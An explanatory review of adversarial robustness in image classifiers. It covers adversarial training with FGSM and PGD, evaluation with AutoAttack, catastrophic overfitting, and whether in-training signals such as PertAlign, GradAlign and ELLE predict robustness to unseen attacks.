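# Robustness measures computed during training, and whether they predict robustness to unseen attacks

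## What can be measured during training, and what counts as an unseen attack

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has altered its input to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into classes. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong, and the change can be too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

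While training a network to resist adversarial inputs, developers can log measures that seem to show how well the training is going, such as accuracy on those inputs, the size of certain gradients, and proven bounds. Whether these measures predict anything about attacks not used in training depends a good deal on which attacks one considers and what one wants to predict.

### Perturbation sets and adversarial training

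Researchers restrict attackers to a fixed set of alterations, called the perturbation set, because an unrestricted attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. The most common perturbation set for images is the ℓ∞ ball, in which each pixel value may change by at most ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), the paper behind a public ranking of robust image classifiers, sets ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. An ℓ2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

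The quantity of interest is worst-case accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in such a set. Nobody can compute it exactly for networks of a useful size. Croce and colleagues note that for ℓp balls the problem is NP-hard even for a single-layer network. Papers instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under one stated attack.

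Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to explain why such small changes do so much damage. Take a model that multiplies n pixel values by n weights and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who moves every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε.

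The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated against its current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input with correct label y, S for the perturbation set, δ for a perturbation in S, and L for the loss, which is high when the model does badly. The attacker chooses δ to maximise the loss, and the developer chooses θ to minimise that maximum. In practice, the training loop takes a batch of images, runs an attack on them using the current weights, and updates the weights on the altered batch.

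All of this depends on the attack coming close to the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that it does. When they restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that a network robust to their attack would be robust to any attack that uses only gradients of the loss. This conjecture is the most optimistic interpretation of a robustness measure logged during training, and much of the later evidence is relevant to it.

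### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It computes the loss on the clean image, works out by backpropagation how the loss changes with each pixel, keeps only the sign of each of those derivatives, and moves every pixel by the full ε in that direction:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

This is the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball for logistic regression. For a deep network, it is based on a linear approximation of the loss and can be much weaker than the worst perturbation if the loss curves within the ball.

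Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It usually starts from a random point in the ball, adds α times the sign of the gradient, projects the result back into the ball if it falls outside, and repeats with a new gradient. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against a PGD attack with seven steps of size 2 and a perturbation limit of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training, and 45.8% under a 20-step version.

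AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble of four attacks and has become a standard test for image classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built it so that nobody has to tune it for each new model. Its parts are:

1. APGD-CE, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed points in the run it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at an unchanged step size, and it then continues from the best point so far. The loss is cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
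2. APGD-DLR, the same procedure with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, again with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's output scores and no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Each attack after the first runs only on the inputs where all earlier attacks failed.

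The second loss is included because the gradient of cross-entropy shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100%. Multiplying all of a network's output scores (its logits) by a large constant changes none of its decisions, but it makes the gradient vanish at ordinary numerical precision. The DLR loss avoids this by dividing the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring other class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so a common factor cancels. For a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD-CE lowered accuracy from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, while APGD-DLR lowered it to 41.16%.

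### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

An attack tries some of the perturbations in the set. If one of them fools the model, the input is certainly not robust. If none does, a successful perturbation may still exist elsewhere in the set. Robust accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. (Certified accuracy, the share of inputs for which a proof covers every perturbation in the set, approaches the same quantity from below.)

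In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define a model's obscurity to an attack f as L(θ) − L̂(θ, f), where L(θ) is the true adversarial risk, meaning the expected loss under the worst perturbation, and L̂(θ, f) is the loss under f. This difference can be very large. PixelDefend, a CIFAR-10 defence, kept 75% accuracy when they reran its original evaluation, but less than 10% when they used an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. An adversarially trained network that started at 47% showed no such drop.

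During training, the logged accuracy under the training attack can rise because the network now has fewer adversarial examples or because the attack has become worse at finding them. The second case includes gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but gradients no longer lead to them. Adversarial training lowers L̂, which can happen through either change.

### What a developer can log

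An in-training measure is a number computed while a model is still training and taken as a sign of its robustness. Such measures are about as old as adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues found that one network's error on clean validation images had gone flat and was no longer a good signal for when to stop. They chose the number of epochs (passes through the data) using the error on adversarial validation images, which was still changing. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial training examples fell steadily during training, and took this as a sign that the classifier was becoming more robust.

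These measures differ in how much extra computation they need. Some need no further pass through the network, because adversarial training already computes the loss on the altered batch, the share of that batch the network gets right, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Because these values come from the training attack, they miss weaknesses that the attack doesn't find.

Other measures need extra forward and backward passes through the model. A developer can run PGD on validation images after each epoch, or compute the gradient at a second point near each input and check how similar the two gradients are. The extra computation matters most to a developer who trains with FGSM to save compute, since 20-step PGD needs about twenty times as many gradient computations per image as FGSM.

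Researchers proposed other measures for finished models: AutoAttack accuracy, certified accuracy, and the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the model's prediction changes. Developers could also compute these on every saved checkpoint (a copy of the weights at some moment in training), and the only obstacle is the amount of computation required. AutoAttack runs 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries on an input that withstands all its attacks, compared with seven iterations for the training attack of Mądry and colleagues. Using a small sample of images would reduce the computation but make the measurements noisier.

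A measure that distinguishes between twenty finished models, each trained differently, may not distinguish between epoch 90 and epoch 100 of a single run, where the differences are likely to be much smaller. A good record on finished models is therefore only a reason to try a measure during training.

### Four meanings of "unseen"

An attack can be unseen because the inputs are new. To test this, the developer runs the training attack, unchanged, on test images. The usual summary is the robust generalization gap, which is robust accuracy on training data minus robust accuracy on test data under the same attack. The adversarial validation error of Goodfellow and colleagues was evidence of this kind, since they both trained and checked the network on FGSM examples. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that even proofs of robustness generally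 cover a specific set of examples and give no guarantee for other inputs.

A second kind of unseen attack is a stronger attack in the same perturbation set, such as AutoAttack on a network trained with seven-step PGD. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the training attack, even if it was the strongest one known, because training has tuned the network against it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs, and all but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues it was only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%, so their conjecture about gradient attacks held up fairly well for that network.

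An adaptive attack also stays inside the perturbation set, but is designed or tuned against a particular defence. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. They broke six of those completely and the other partially. A typical target cleaned each image with a step that has no usable derivative, then passed it to an ordinary classifier. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the cleaning step on the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing when computing gradients.

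AutoAttack is not adaptive in this sense, and it can overestimate a model's robustness. One network by Xiao and colleagues had a reported accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack cut to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues noticed that Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, was much more effective than the gradient-based parts, which is a common sign of masking. They restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, and accuracy fell to 7.40%.

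Finally, the attacker may use a different perturbation set, such as a larger ε, an ℓ2 ball instead of an ℓ∞ ball, a rotation, or a change of colour. Carlini and colleagues hold that such an attack does not break a defence that was never claimed to resist it, though its success may show that the defence is of limited use. According to Athalye and colleagues, training on ℓ∞ adversarial examples alone gives only limited robustness under other distance measures. Even with the same kind of ball, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lost accuracy sharply soon after ε passed that value.

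A stronger or adaptive attack gives a better estimate of the same worst-case accuracy, so an unexpected result means the earlier estimate was inaccurate. New inputs or a different perturbation set change the quantity being estimated. Even an exact measurement of worst-case accuracy on the training images could therefore be a poor predictor of worst-case accuracy on new inputs or under a different perturbation set.

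### Four things a measure might predict

The most demanding use of an in-training measure is to predict the level of robust accuracy under a held-out attack, one used only for evaluation. Mądry and colleagues reported accuracy on test images of 50.0% under the training attack and 45.8% under the 20-step attack, so using the first figure to predict the second would overestimate robustness by about four points.

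When choosing between models, only their ranking matters, so an error of four points is harmless if every model shares it. But errors can differ enough between models to reverse the ranking. Under APGD-CE alone, a CIFAR-10 model by Zhang and Xu scored 71.40% and one by Carmon and colleagues scored 61.74%. Under the full AutoAttack, they scored 36.45% and 59.53%, respectively.

Choosing the best checkpoint of a single run is a narrower task. The developer keeps only one set of weights, so errors matter a great deal among the top checkpoints and not at all among the middling ones. Predicting an imminent collapse is a different task, because the measure has to change before robustness is lost. An example is catastrophic overfitting, in which accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses while accuracy under a one-step training attack stays high or rises.

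For rankings, a common yardstick is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. Take every possible pair of models and check whether the measure and the held-out attack put the two in the same order. With C pairs that agree, D that disagree, n models and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means exactly reversed ones, and 0 means that agreements and disagreements cancel. Here is an example with invented numbers, for four checkpoints of one training run:

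| Checkpoint | Accuracy under the training attack | Accuracy under a held-out attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 44% |
| B | 52% | 46% |
| C | 55% | 47% |
| D | 90% | 0% |

The four checkpoints form six pairs. The two rankings agree on A–B, A–C and B–C. They disagree on A–D, B–D and C–D because D has the highest reading under the training attack and the lowest accuracy under the held-out one. So tau is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best reading would have picked the worst of the four, although the measure ranked the other three correctly.

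Something similar happens with real models. Croce and Hein list 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 and give each one's accuracy under APGD-CE and under the full AutoAttack. Among the ten models that did best under AutoAttack, 44 of the 45 pairs are in the same order under both attacks (tau = 0.96). Across all 25, 184 pairs are in the same order and 116 are not, and tau drops to 0.23. These are finished models, and APGD-CE is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, so the comparison if anything favors agreement. Picking the ten best by AutoAttack also removes the models whose robustness APGD-CE overstated most, and a developer can't select models this way in the middle of training.

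Tau does not measure the size of a mistake. In the invented example, it would still be 0 if checkpoint D had scored 43% instead of 0% under the held-out attack, even though choosing D would then have lowered the score by four points rather than 47. Tau also does not account for timing, so it cannot show whether a reading changed ten epochs before a collapse or ten epochs after.

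## Accuracy against the training attack, and gradient signals that warn of its collapse

Accuracy under the training attack is the robustness measure that takes the least compute to log. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, gave an early reason to distrust it. At the time, researchers typically used an algorithm to find adversarial examples, added them to the training set, retrained the network, and ran the same algorithm again. If it found fewer, they concluded that the network had become more robust. Bastani and colleagues suspected that such a network might only have learned to withstand that one algorithm, so they tested it with a second algorithm.

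### Overfitting to one attack

They started from pointwise robustness, ρ(f, x), which is the ℓ∞ distance from an input x to the nearest input that the network f classifies differently. From it they defined two statistics:

adversarial frequency: φ(f, ε) = Pr[ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

adversarial severity: μ(f, ε) = E[ρ(f, x) | ρ(f, x) ≤ ε]

Adversarial frequency is the share of inputs that have an adversarial example within ε. Adversarial severity is the average distance to the nearest adversarial example among those inputs, so a smaller value is worse. If four images have distances of 5, 15, 30 and 40 and ε is 20, the frequency is 50% and the severity is 10.

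Computing ρ exactly is intractable, so they compared two ways of estimating it. The baseline, from Szegedy and colleagues, uses a general-purpose optimiser to look for a small perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class. The new algorithm uses the piecewise linearity of many networks, which means that each image lies in a region where the network is exactly linear. It solves a linear program to find the nearest point in that region where the second most probable class overtakes the first. Either algorithm can miss a closer adversarial example and so underestimate the frequency.

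Bastani and colleagues then fine-tuned LeNet, a small network for MNIST digits, for two rounds on examples from one algorithm or the other. They set ε to 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Network | Frequency, baseline | Frequency, linear program | Severity, baseline | Severity, linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Fine-tuned on baseline examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | 10.9 | 12.4 |
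| Fine-tuned on linear-program examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | 12.2 | 11.7 |

Fine-tuning on baseline examples reduced the frequency of adversarial examples by a quarter when measured with the baseline, but by less than 3% when measured with the linear program. The two algorithms also ranked the two fine-tuned networks in opposite orders. FGSM was even less informative. On the original network, it found one adversarial example among 10,000 test images, while the linear program found them for about 7% of the images.

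This evidence concerns a different attack within the same perturbation set and comes from finished versions of one small network. The differences are also modest, at most about two percentage points.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The same problem can be much worse when developers train with FGSM to save time. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at ε = 8/255. FGSM training took about 12 minutes, while seven-step PGD with the same speed-ups took 69. They tried several versions of FGSM, some starting from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball instead of the clean image. They tested the models with a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

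| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
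| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called the failure in the first and fifth rows catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, so the problem isn't a failure to generalize to new inputs. Robust overfitting, by contrast, is a gradual decline on test data. The rows with early stopping show roughly how the models performed before collapse. Both had 39–40% accuracy under PGD and about 71% on clean images. Without early stopping, clean accuracy ended about 15 points higher while accuracy under PGD was zero, so clean accuracy gives no warning of the collapse.

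Choosing between models by their accuracy under FGSM can favor those with no robustness to stronger attacks. In *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), CIFAR-10 models trained with FGSM from the clean image averaged 69.65% accuracy under FGSM, but 0.01% under ten-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack. Models trained with FGSM from a random start averaged only 53.32% under FGSM, but 47.16% under ten-step PGD and 42.48% under AutoAttack.

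On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, their FGSM-trained models classified 36.61% of clean images correctly and 88.21% of attacked ones. This can't reflect real robustness, because the perturbation set includes the unaltered image, so worst-case accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. When attacked accuracy is higher than clean accuracy on the same images, the attack must be failing. Comparing the two takes little computation, but it would miss many collapses, including a typical one among the CIFAR-10 models above, which averaged 83.80% accuracy on clean images and 69.65% under FGSM.

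The timing of the collapse varies a lot. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) reports it at around epoch 13 and finds that it also happens with a one-step version of DeepFool, a different attack. In *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021), accuracy under seven-step PGD fell to almost zero after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) describes collapses at around epochs 30 and 180.

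Whether a run collapses also seems to depend on chance. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM, accuracy under PGD averaged 15.95% with a standard deviation of 21.98 points. A spread that large suggests that only some of the runs collapsed, although all used the same settings.

Collapse is more likely with a large step and with certain kinds of training data. In the table above, increasing the step from 8/255 to 10/255 improved robustness, but a step of 16/255 destroyed it. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size*, found a similar pattern for ATTA, another training method that takes little compute. They also sorted the images by the size of the loss gradient and trained on subsets. At ε = 12/255, training collapsed on the images with large gradients but not on those with small ones. Ortiz-Jimenez,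 de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, induced collapse by modifying ordinary image datasets with features that help a network classify but are not enough for robust classification.

Training with a weak attack can work well if it doesn't collapse. Wong and colleagues used exact verification to compute the worst-case accuracy of small MNIST networks at a perturbation limit of 0.1. It was 96.8% for a network trained with random-start FGSM and 96.7% for one trained with 40-step PGD. So a developer who trains with FGSM mostly needs to know whether the run has collapsed or is about to.

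### Why one step can miss

Define the margin on an image as the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, so the classifier is right as long as the margin is positive. Let t be the fraction of the FGSM step taken, from 0 at the clean image to 1 at the full step. Here is an invented margin along that line:

m(t) = 1 − 8t + 8t²

The margin is 1 at the clean image and −1 at half the FGSM step. Its slope at the clean image is −8, so the linear approximation behind FGSM predicts a margin of −7 after the full step. The actual margin there is 1, so the classifier is right about the image FGSM produces.

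If PGD instead takes steps a quarter as long, the margin is −0.5 after one step, so the input is already an adversarial example. After two steps the margin is −1 and the slope is zero, so PGD stays there.

When FGSM is the training attack, this image counts as correctly classified in the training log. The weight update doesn't use the loss at half the step, so training can lower its loss by raising the margin only at the full FGSM step.

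### Epsilon overfitting

Teymourian and colleagues found this sort of pattern in collapsed models and named it epsilon overfitting. A model with this problem withstands FGSM steps of some sizes and fails on others, often smaller ones. They trained CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 and then tested them at other values:

| Test ε | Trained with FGSM: accuracy under FGSM | Trained with FGSM: accuracy under PGD | Random-start FGSM: accuracy under FGSM | Random-start FGSM: accuracy under PGD |
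|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 72.47% | 71.76% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.77% | 62.72% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 49.29% | 41.89% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 38.17% | 24.40% |
| 17/255 | 41.18% | 0.04% | 30.17% | 10.64% |

The random-start model loses accuracy steadily as the perturbation grows. The collapsed model's accuracy rises from 38% at 3/255 to 91% at 5/255. Worst-case accuracy can't rise, because every perturbation allowed at 3/255 is also allowed at 5/255. A developer could check for such a rise by trying one or two shorter steps along the FGSM direction, each of which needs only one extra forward pass. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2020) built a training method on a similar idea, trying several fractions of the step and training on the one where the model does worst.

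According to Teymourian and colleagues, epsilon overfitting arises when the training perturbations are fairly large and vary little in size or direction. When they trained with a larger ε, the peak in accuracy under FGSM moved to larger perturbations. Wong and colleagues had similarly argued that FGSM, when started from the clean image, changes each pixel value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. A random start adds variety, but not always enough. The random-start WideResNet-28 models that Teymourian and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 92.10% accuracy under FGSM and 0.00% under AutoAttack.

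### GradAlign, abnormal adversarial examples and ELLE

If the loss is close to linear inside the perturbation set, one large attack step works about as well as many small ones. The main warning signals are therefore signs that the loss has stopped being linear. Researchers first proposed GradAlign, abnormal adversarial examples and ELLE as a basis for training-loss penalties meant to prevent collapse, but a developer can also just log them.

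**GradAlign** comes from Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. It is the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at the clean image and the loss gradient at a random nearby point:

GradAlign = cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

Each component of η is a random number between −ε and ε. The cosine similarity of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a linear loss, the gradient is the same everywhere, so GradAlign is 1.

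**Abnormal adversarial examples** are attacked images whose loss is lower than it was before the attack step:

L(x + η + δ) < L(x + η)

Here η is the random start and δ is the FGSM step. The step is meant to raise the loss, so a lower loss means that it overshot or went the wrong way. The signal is the share of images in a batch for which this happens. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) introduced a penalty on these abnormal examples in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*. FGSM training already runs the network at both points, so counting the abnormal examples needs no extra pass.

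**ELLE** is a local linearity error from Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*. It takes two random points a and b in the ball around an image and a third point c on the line between them, with c = (1 − s)a + sb for a random s between 0 and 1. The error is

|L(c) − (1 − s)L(a) − sL(b)|²

For a linear loss, the value at c is the weighted average of the other two values, so the error is 0. Computing the error takes three forward passes and no gradients.

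The invented margin shows how the two loss-based signals differ. If the loss is minus the margin, it is −1 at the clean image, 1 at half the step and −1 at the full step. If ELLE happened to sample the two ends and their midpoint, the error would be |1 − (−1)|² = 4, a clear sign of curvature. The share of abnormal examples would not include this image, because its loss is no lower after the full step than before it. It would include the image only if the margin at the full step rose above 1.

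### PertAlign

Teymourian and colleagues designed PertAlign, short for perturbation alignment, as a monitor. It compares the gradient that FGSM uses to choose its step with the gradient at the point where the step ends:

PertAlign = cos(∇ₓL(x′), ∇ₓL(x′ + δ))

Here x′ is the image after the random start. Suppose an image has only two pixel values and the first gradient is (3, 4). If the second gradient is (4, 3), the dot product is 24, both lengths are 5, and PertAlign is 24/25 = 0.96. FGSM would step in the same direction from both points. If the second gradient is (4, −3), the dot product is 0 and so is PertAlign. The best direction for the second pixel value has reversed, which a single step can't account for.

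PertAlign adds almost no computation because FGSM training already computes almost everything it needs. The first gradient is the one that produces the perturbation. The training loop then backpropagates the loss on the perturbed image through the network to update the weights, and extending this backward pass one layer further, to the pixels, gives the second gradient. Teymourian and colleagues count two forward and two backward passes per batch for their method, the same as for ordinary FGSM training. For training with a GradAlign or ELLE penalty, they count three forward and two backward passes and about three times the memory.

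They also proved a lemma that relates PertAlign to the curvature of the loss. Write g for the first gradient, H for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, v for the direction of the step and α for its size. For small α,

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖², where h = Hv/‖g‖

and h⊥ is the part of h perpendicular to g. The reasoning is fairly short. Moving the image by αv changes the gradient from g to about g + αHv. The part of that change parallel to g makes the gradient longer or shorter. The perpendicular part turns it, by an angle of about α‖h⊥‖ in radians, and the cosine of a small angle θ is about 1 − θ²/2.

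The approximation is good while the loss is nearly linear and poor once a collapse is under way. In the two-pixel example, when the gradient changes from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the change is (1, −1), and the part of it perpendicular to the original gradient has length 1.4. Dividing by the original gradient's length of 5 gives 0.28, and 1 − 0.28²/2 is 0.961, close to the true cosine of 0.96. When the gradient changes from (3, 4) to (4, −3), the perpendicular part has length 5, so the formula gives 1 − 1²/2 = 0.5, but the true cosine is 0. During a collapse, a low PertAlign still indicates strong curvature, but the formula no longer gives the amount.

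The lemma also leaves out curvature along the gradient, which is the kind in the invented margin. There the slope of the loss is 8 at the clean image, 4 at a quarter of the step, 0 at half and −8 at the full step. The cosine between the gradient and its value at the clean image therefore jumps from 1 to −1 at the halfway point. PertAlign, measured at the full step, would detect this reversal, but it would miss a curve that flattened out without reversing.

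GradAlign and PertAlign differ mainly in where they take the second gradient. GradAlign uses a random direction and PertAlign uses the direction of the attack, where curvature is usually higher, so GradAlign tends to have the higher values. Teymourian and colleagues found that the gap between them disappears during a collapse, which suggests that the loss has become strongly curved in almost every direction. (The same comparison can be made at every step along a PGD attack's path.)

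### How early the signals change

Teymourian and colleagues tracked the signals batch by batch while training a CIFAR-10 model with FGSM. PertAlign and GradAlign began to fall at about batch 3775, before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD at about batch 3825. Two other signals began to rise only after that: the share of abnormal adversarial examples, and the divergence between the model's output probabilities on clean and attacked images.

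The paper is inconsistent about when ELLE reacts. A figure caption lists it among the later signals, but the appendix says it starts to rise at the same time as PertAlign and peaks much later. ELLE also has no upper limit, and its change became visible only after taking the logarithm and rescaling it.

There is also some disagreement about when abnormal adversarial examples appear. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few appear before the collapse. Both observations could be true if a few appear early and their share rises only once the collapse has begun. An alarm triggered by the first abnormal example would then give early warning, but it might also go off in runs that never collapse.

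Two older signals appear to accompany a collapse rather than predict it. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, the gap between a network's output scores on FGSM examples and on PGD examples stayed small early in training and widened rapidly after the collapse. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) tracks a quantity called R_ε, which rose at first during one-step training on MNIST and then fell rapidly, a sign that the one-step attack could no longer produce useful adversarial examples.

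At a batch size of 128, the size used for the main CIFAR-10 results, an epoch has 391 batches, so the 50-batch lead was only about an eighth of an epoch. A developer who checked PertAlign once per epoch would probably miss the warning, but an automatic rule that checks every batch could still use it, for example to shorten the attack step.

Developers can instead measure accuracy under PGD directly. Wong and colleagues did this on a small batch of training data and stopped the run when accuracy dropped. A ten-step PGD attack on one batch takes about ten gradient computations, while one-step training takes about 100 for 50 batches, so one check every 50 batches would add roughly a tenth to the computation. The check detects the collapse only after it has started. If the developer has kept a recent checkpoint, little training is lost, though resuming with the same attack could lead to another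 collapse.

Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, monitored accuracy under PGD and switched the training attack to PGD when that accuracy fell. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using PertAlign to trigger the switch instead, because the PGD checks take up most of that method's running time.

### Other datasets and architectures

In an appendix, Teymourian and colleagues track PertAlign across several datasets, architectures and one-step training methods. Drops in PertAlign coincided with drops in accuracy under PGD. In one run the model collapsed, recovered temporarily and collapsed again, and PertAlign fell and rose with it. This is good evidence that PertAlign detects collapses in more than one setting, but weaker evidence that it predicts them, because the CIFAR-10 run is the only one for which they report how many batches in advance it fell.

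Their training method, SORA, is a further test, since it acts on a closely related number. It estimates the best step size as

α* = α / (1 − pᵀg′/‖g‖₁)

where p is the sign of the first gradient g, g′ is the gradient after a step of size α, and ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in g. In the invented example, g is 8, g′ is −8 and α is 1, so α* is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, exactly where the margin is lowest. The formula assumes a quadratic loss, which the example has and a real network has only approximately. In practice SORA uses a fixed numerator, sets an upper limit on the step, smooths the estimate over past batches, and draws a random step size between 0 and α* for each pixel value.

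On PathMNIST, a set of small images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, SORA kept adjusting its step and reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 0.42% for plain FGSM training and 1.90% for N-FGSM, a variant with more random noise. Without the adaptive step, SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%, so the gradient information was useful there. However, two of SORA's settings were chosen on PathMNIST, which gives it some advantage in the comparison. Raising one of them, the fixed numerator, from 0.02 to 0.05 with the rest unchanged cut accuracy under PGD to 19.90%.

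The CIFAR-10 result provides much less evidence about the signal. SORA used the largest step allowed throughout training, except in a few early batches, so the adaptive part did almost nothing and the random step sizes probably prevented a collapse. SORA also did no better than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10 (43.83% against 43.95% under AutoAttack), and it did worse on Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet-28 (14.31% against 16.58%).

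### False alarms

A warning signal is useful only if it doesn't also trigger in runs that avoid collapse, and there is little evidence on this. When Teymourian and colleagues trained a model with SORA on CIFAR-10 and it did not collapse, all the signals changed smoothly. That is encouraging, but SORA is designed to keep the loss nearly linear along the attack direction, so this was an easy test. A harder test would apply a threshold fixed in advance to ordinary FGSM runs with different random seeds, some of which collapse and some of which don't. This would give a false-alarm rate, which traces of individual runs can't provide.

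The false alarm rate per batch would have to be very low. A run of 30 epochs with 391 batches each has 11,730 batches. If a healthy batch had a one in 10,000 chance of setting off the alarm, the average healthy run would still produce about 1.2 false alarms. Averaging over several batches or requiring several low readings in a row would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would also delay the warning and use up part of a 50-batch lead.

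A threshold that works on one dataset may not work on another. PertAlign was lower on average on PathMNIST than on CIFAR-10, even with SORA, so a threshold set just below the normal CIFAR-10 values could trigger repeated warnings on PathMNIST. ELLE is even harder to calibrate. Teymourian and colleagues saw values around 10²⁰ on WideResNet models, large enough to cause numerical overflow when they used ELLE as a penalty.

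It's also unclear what should count as a false alarm. In the run that collapsed, recovered and collapsed again, the first drop in PertAlign was a correct warning, but a developer who checked the model only right after the recovery would have called it a false alarm.

These comparisons can also miss failures, because they define a collapse by accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack, a stronger attack within the same perturbation set, can leave a model with very little accuracy when ten-step PGD shows it as merely weakened. On PathMNIST, the N-FGSM models kept 18.84% accuracy under ten-step PGD and 1.90% under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28 models trained with NuAT, a method that penalises differences between outputs on clean and attacked images, kept 29.37% under ten-step PGD and 7.13% under AutoAttack.

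### Ranking models that do not collapse

The comparisons of warning signals are about the timing of a collapse. They don't show whether a model with a PertAlign of 0.9 is more robust than one with 0.8 when neither has collapsed.

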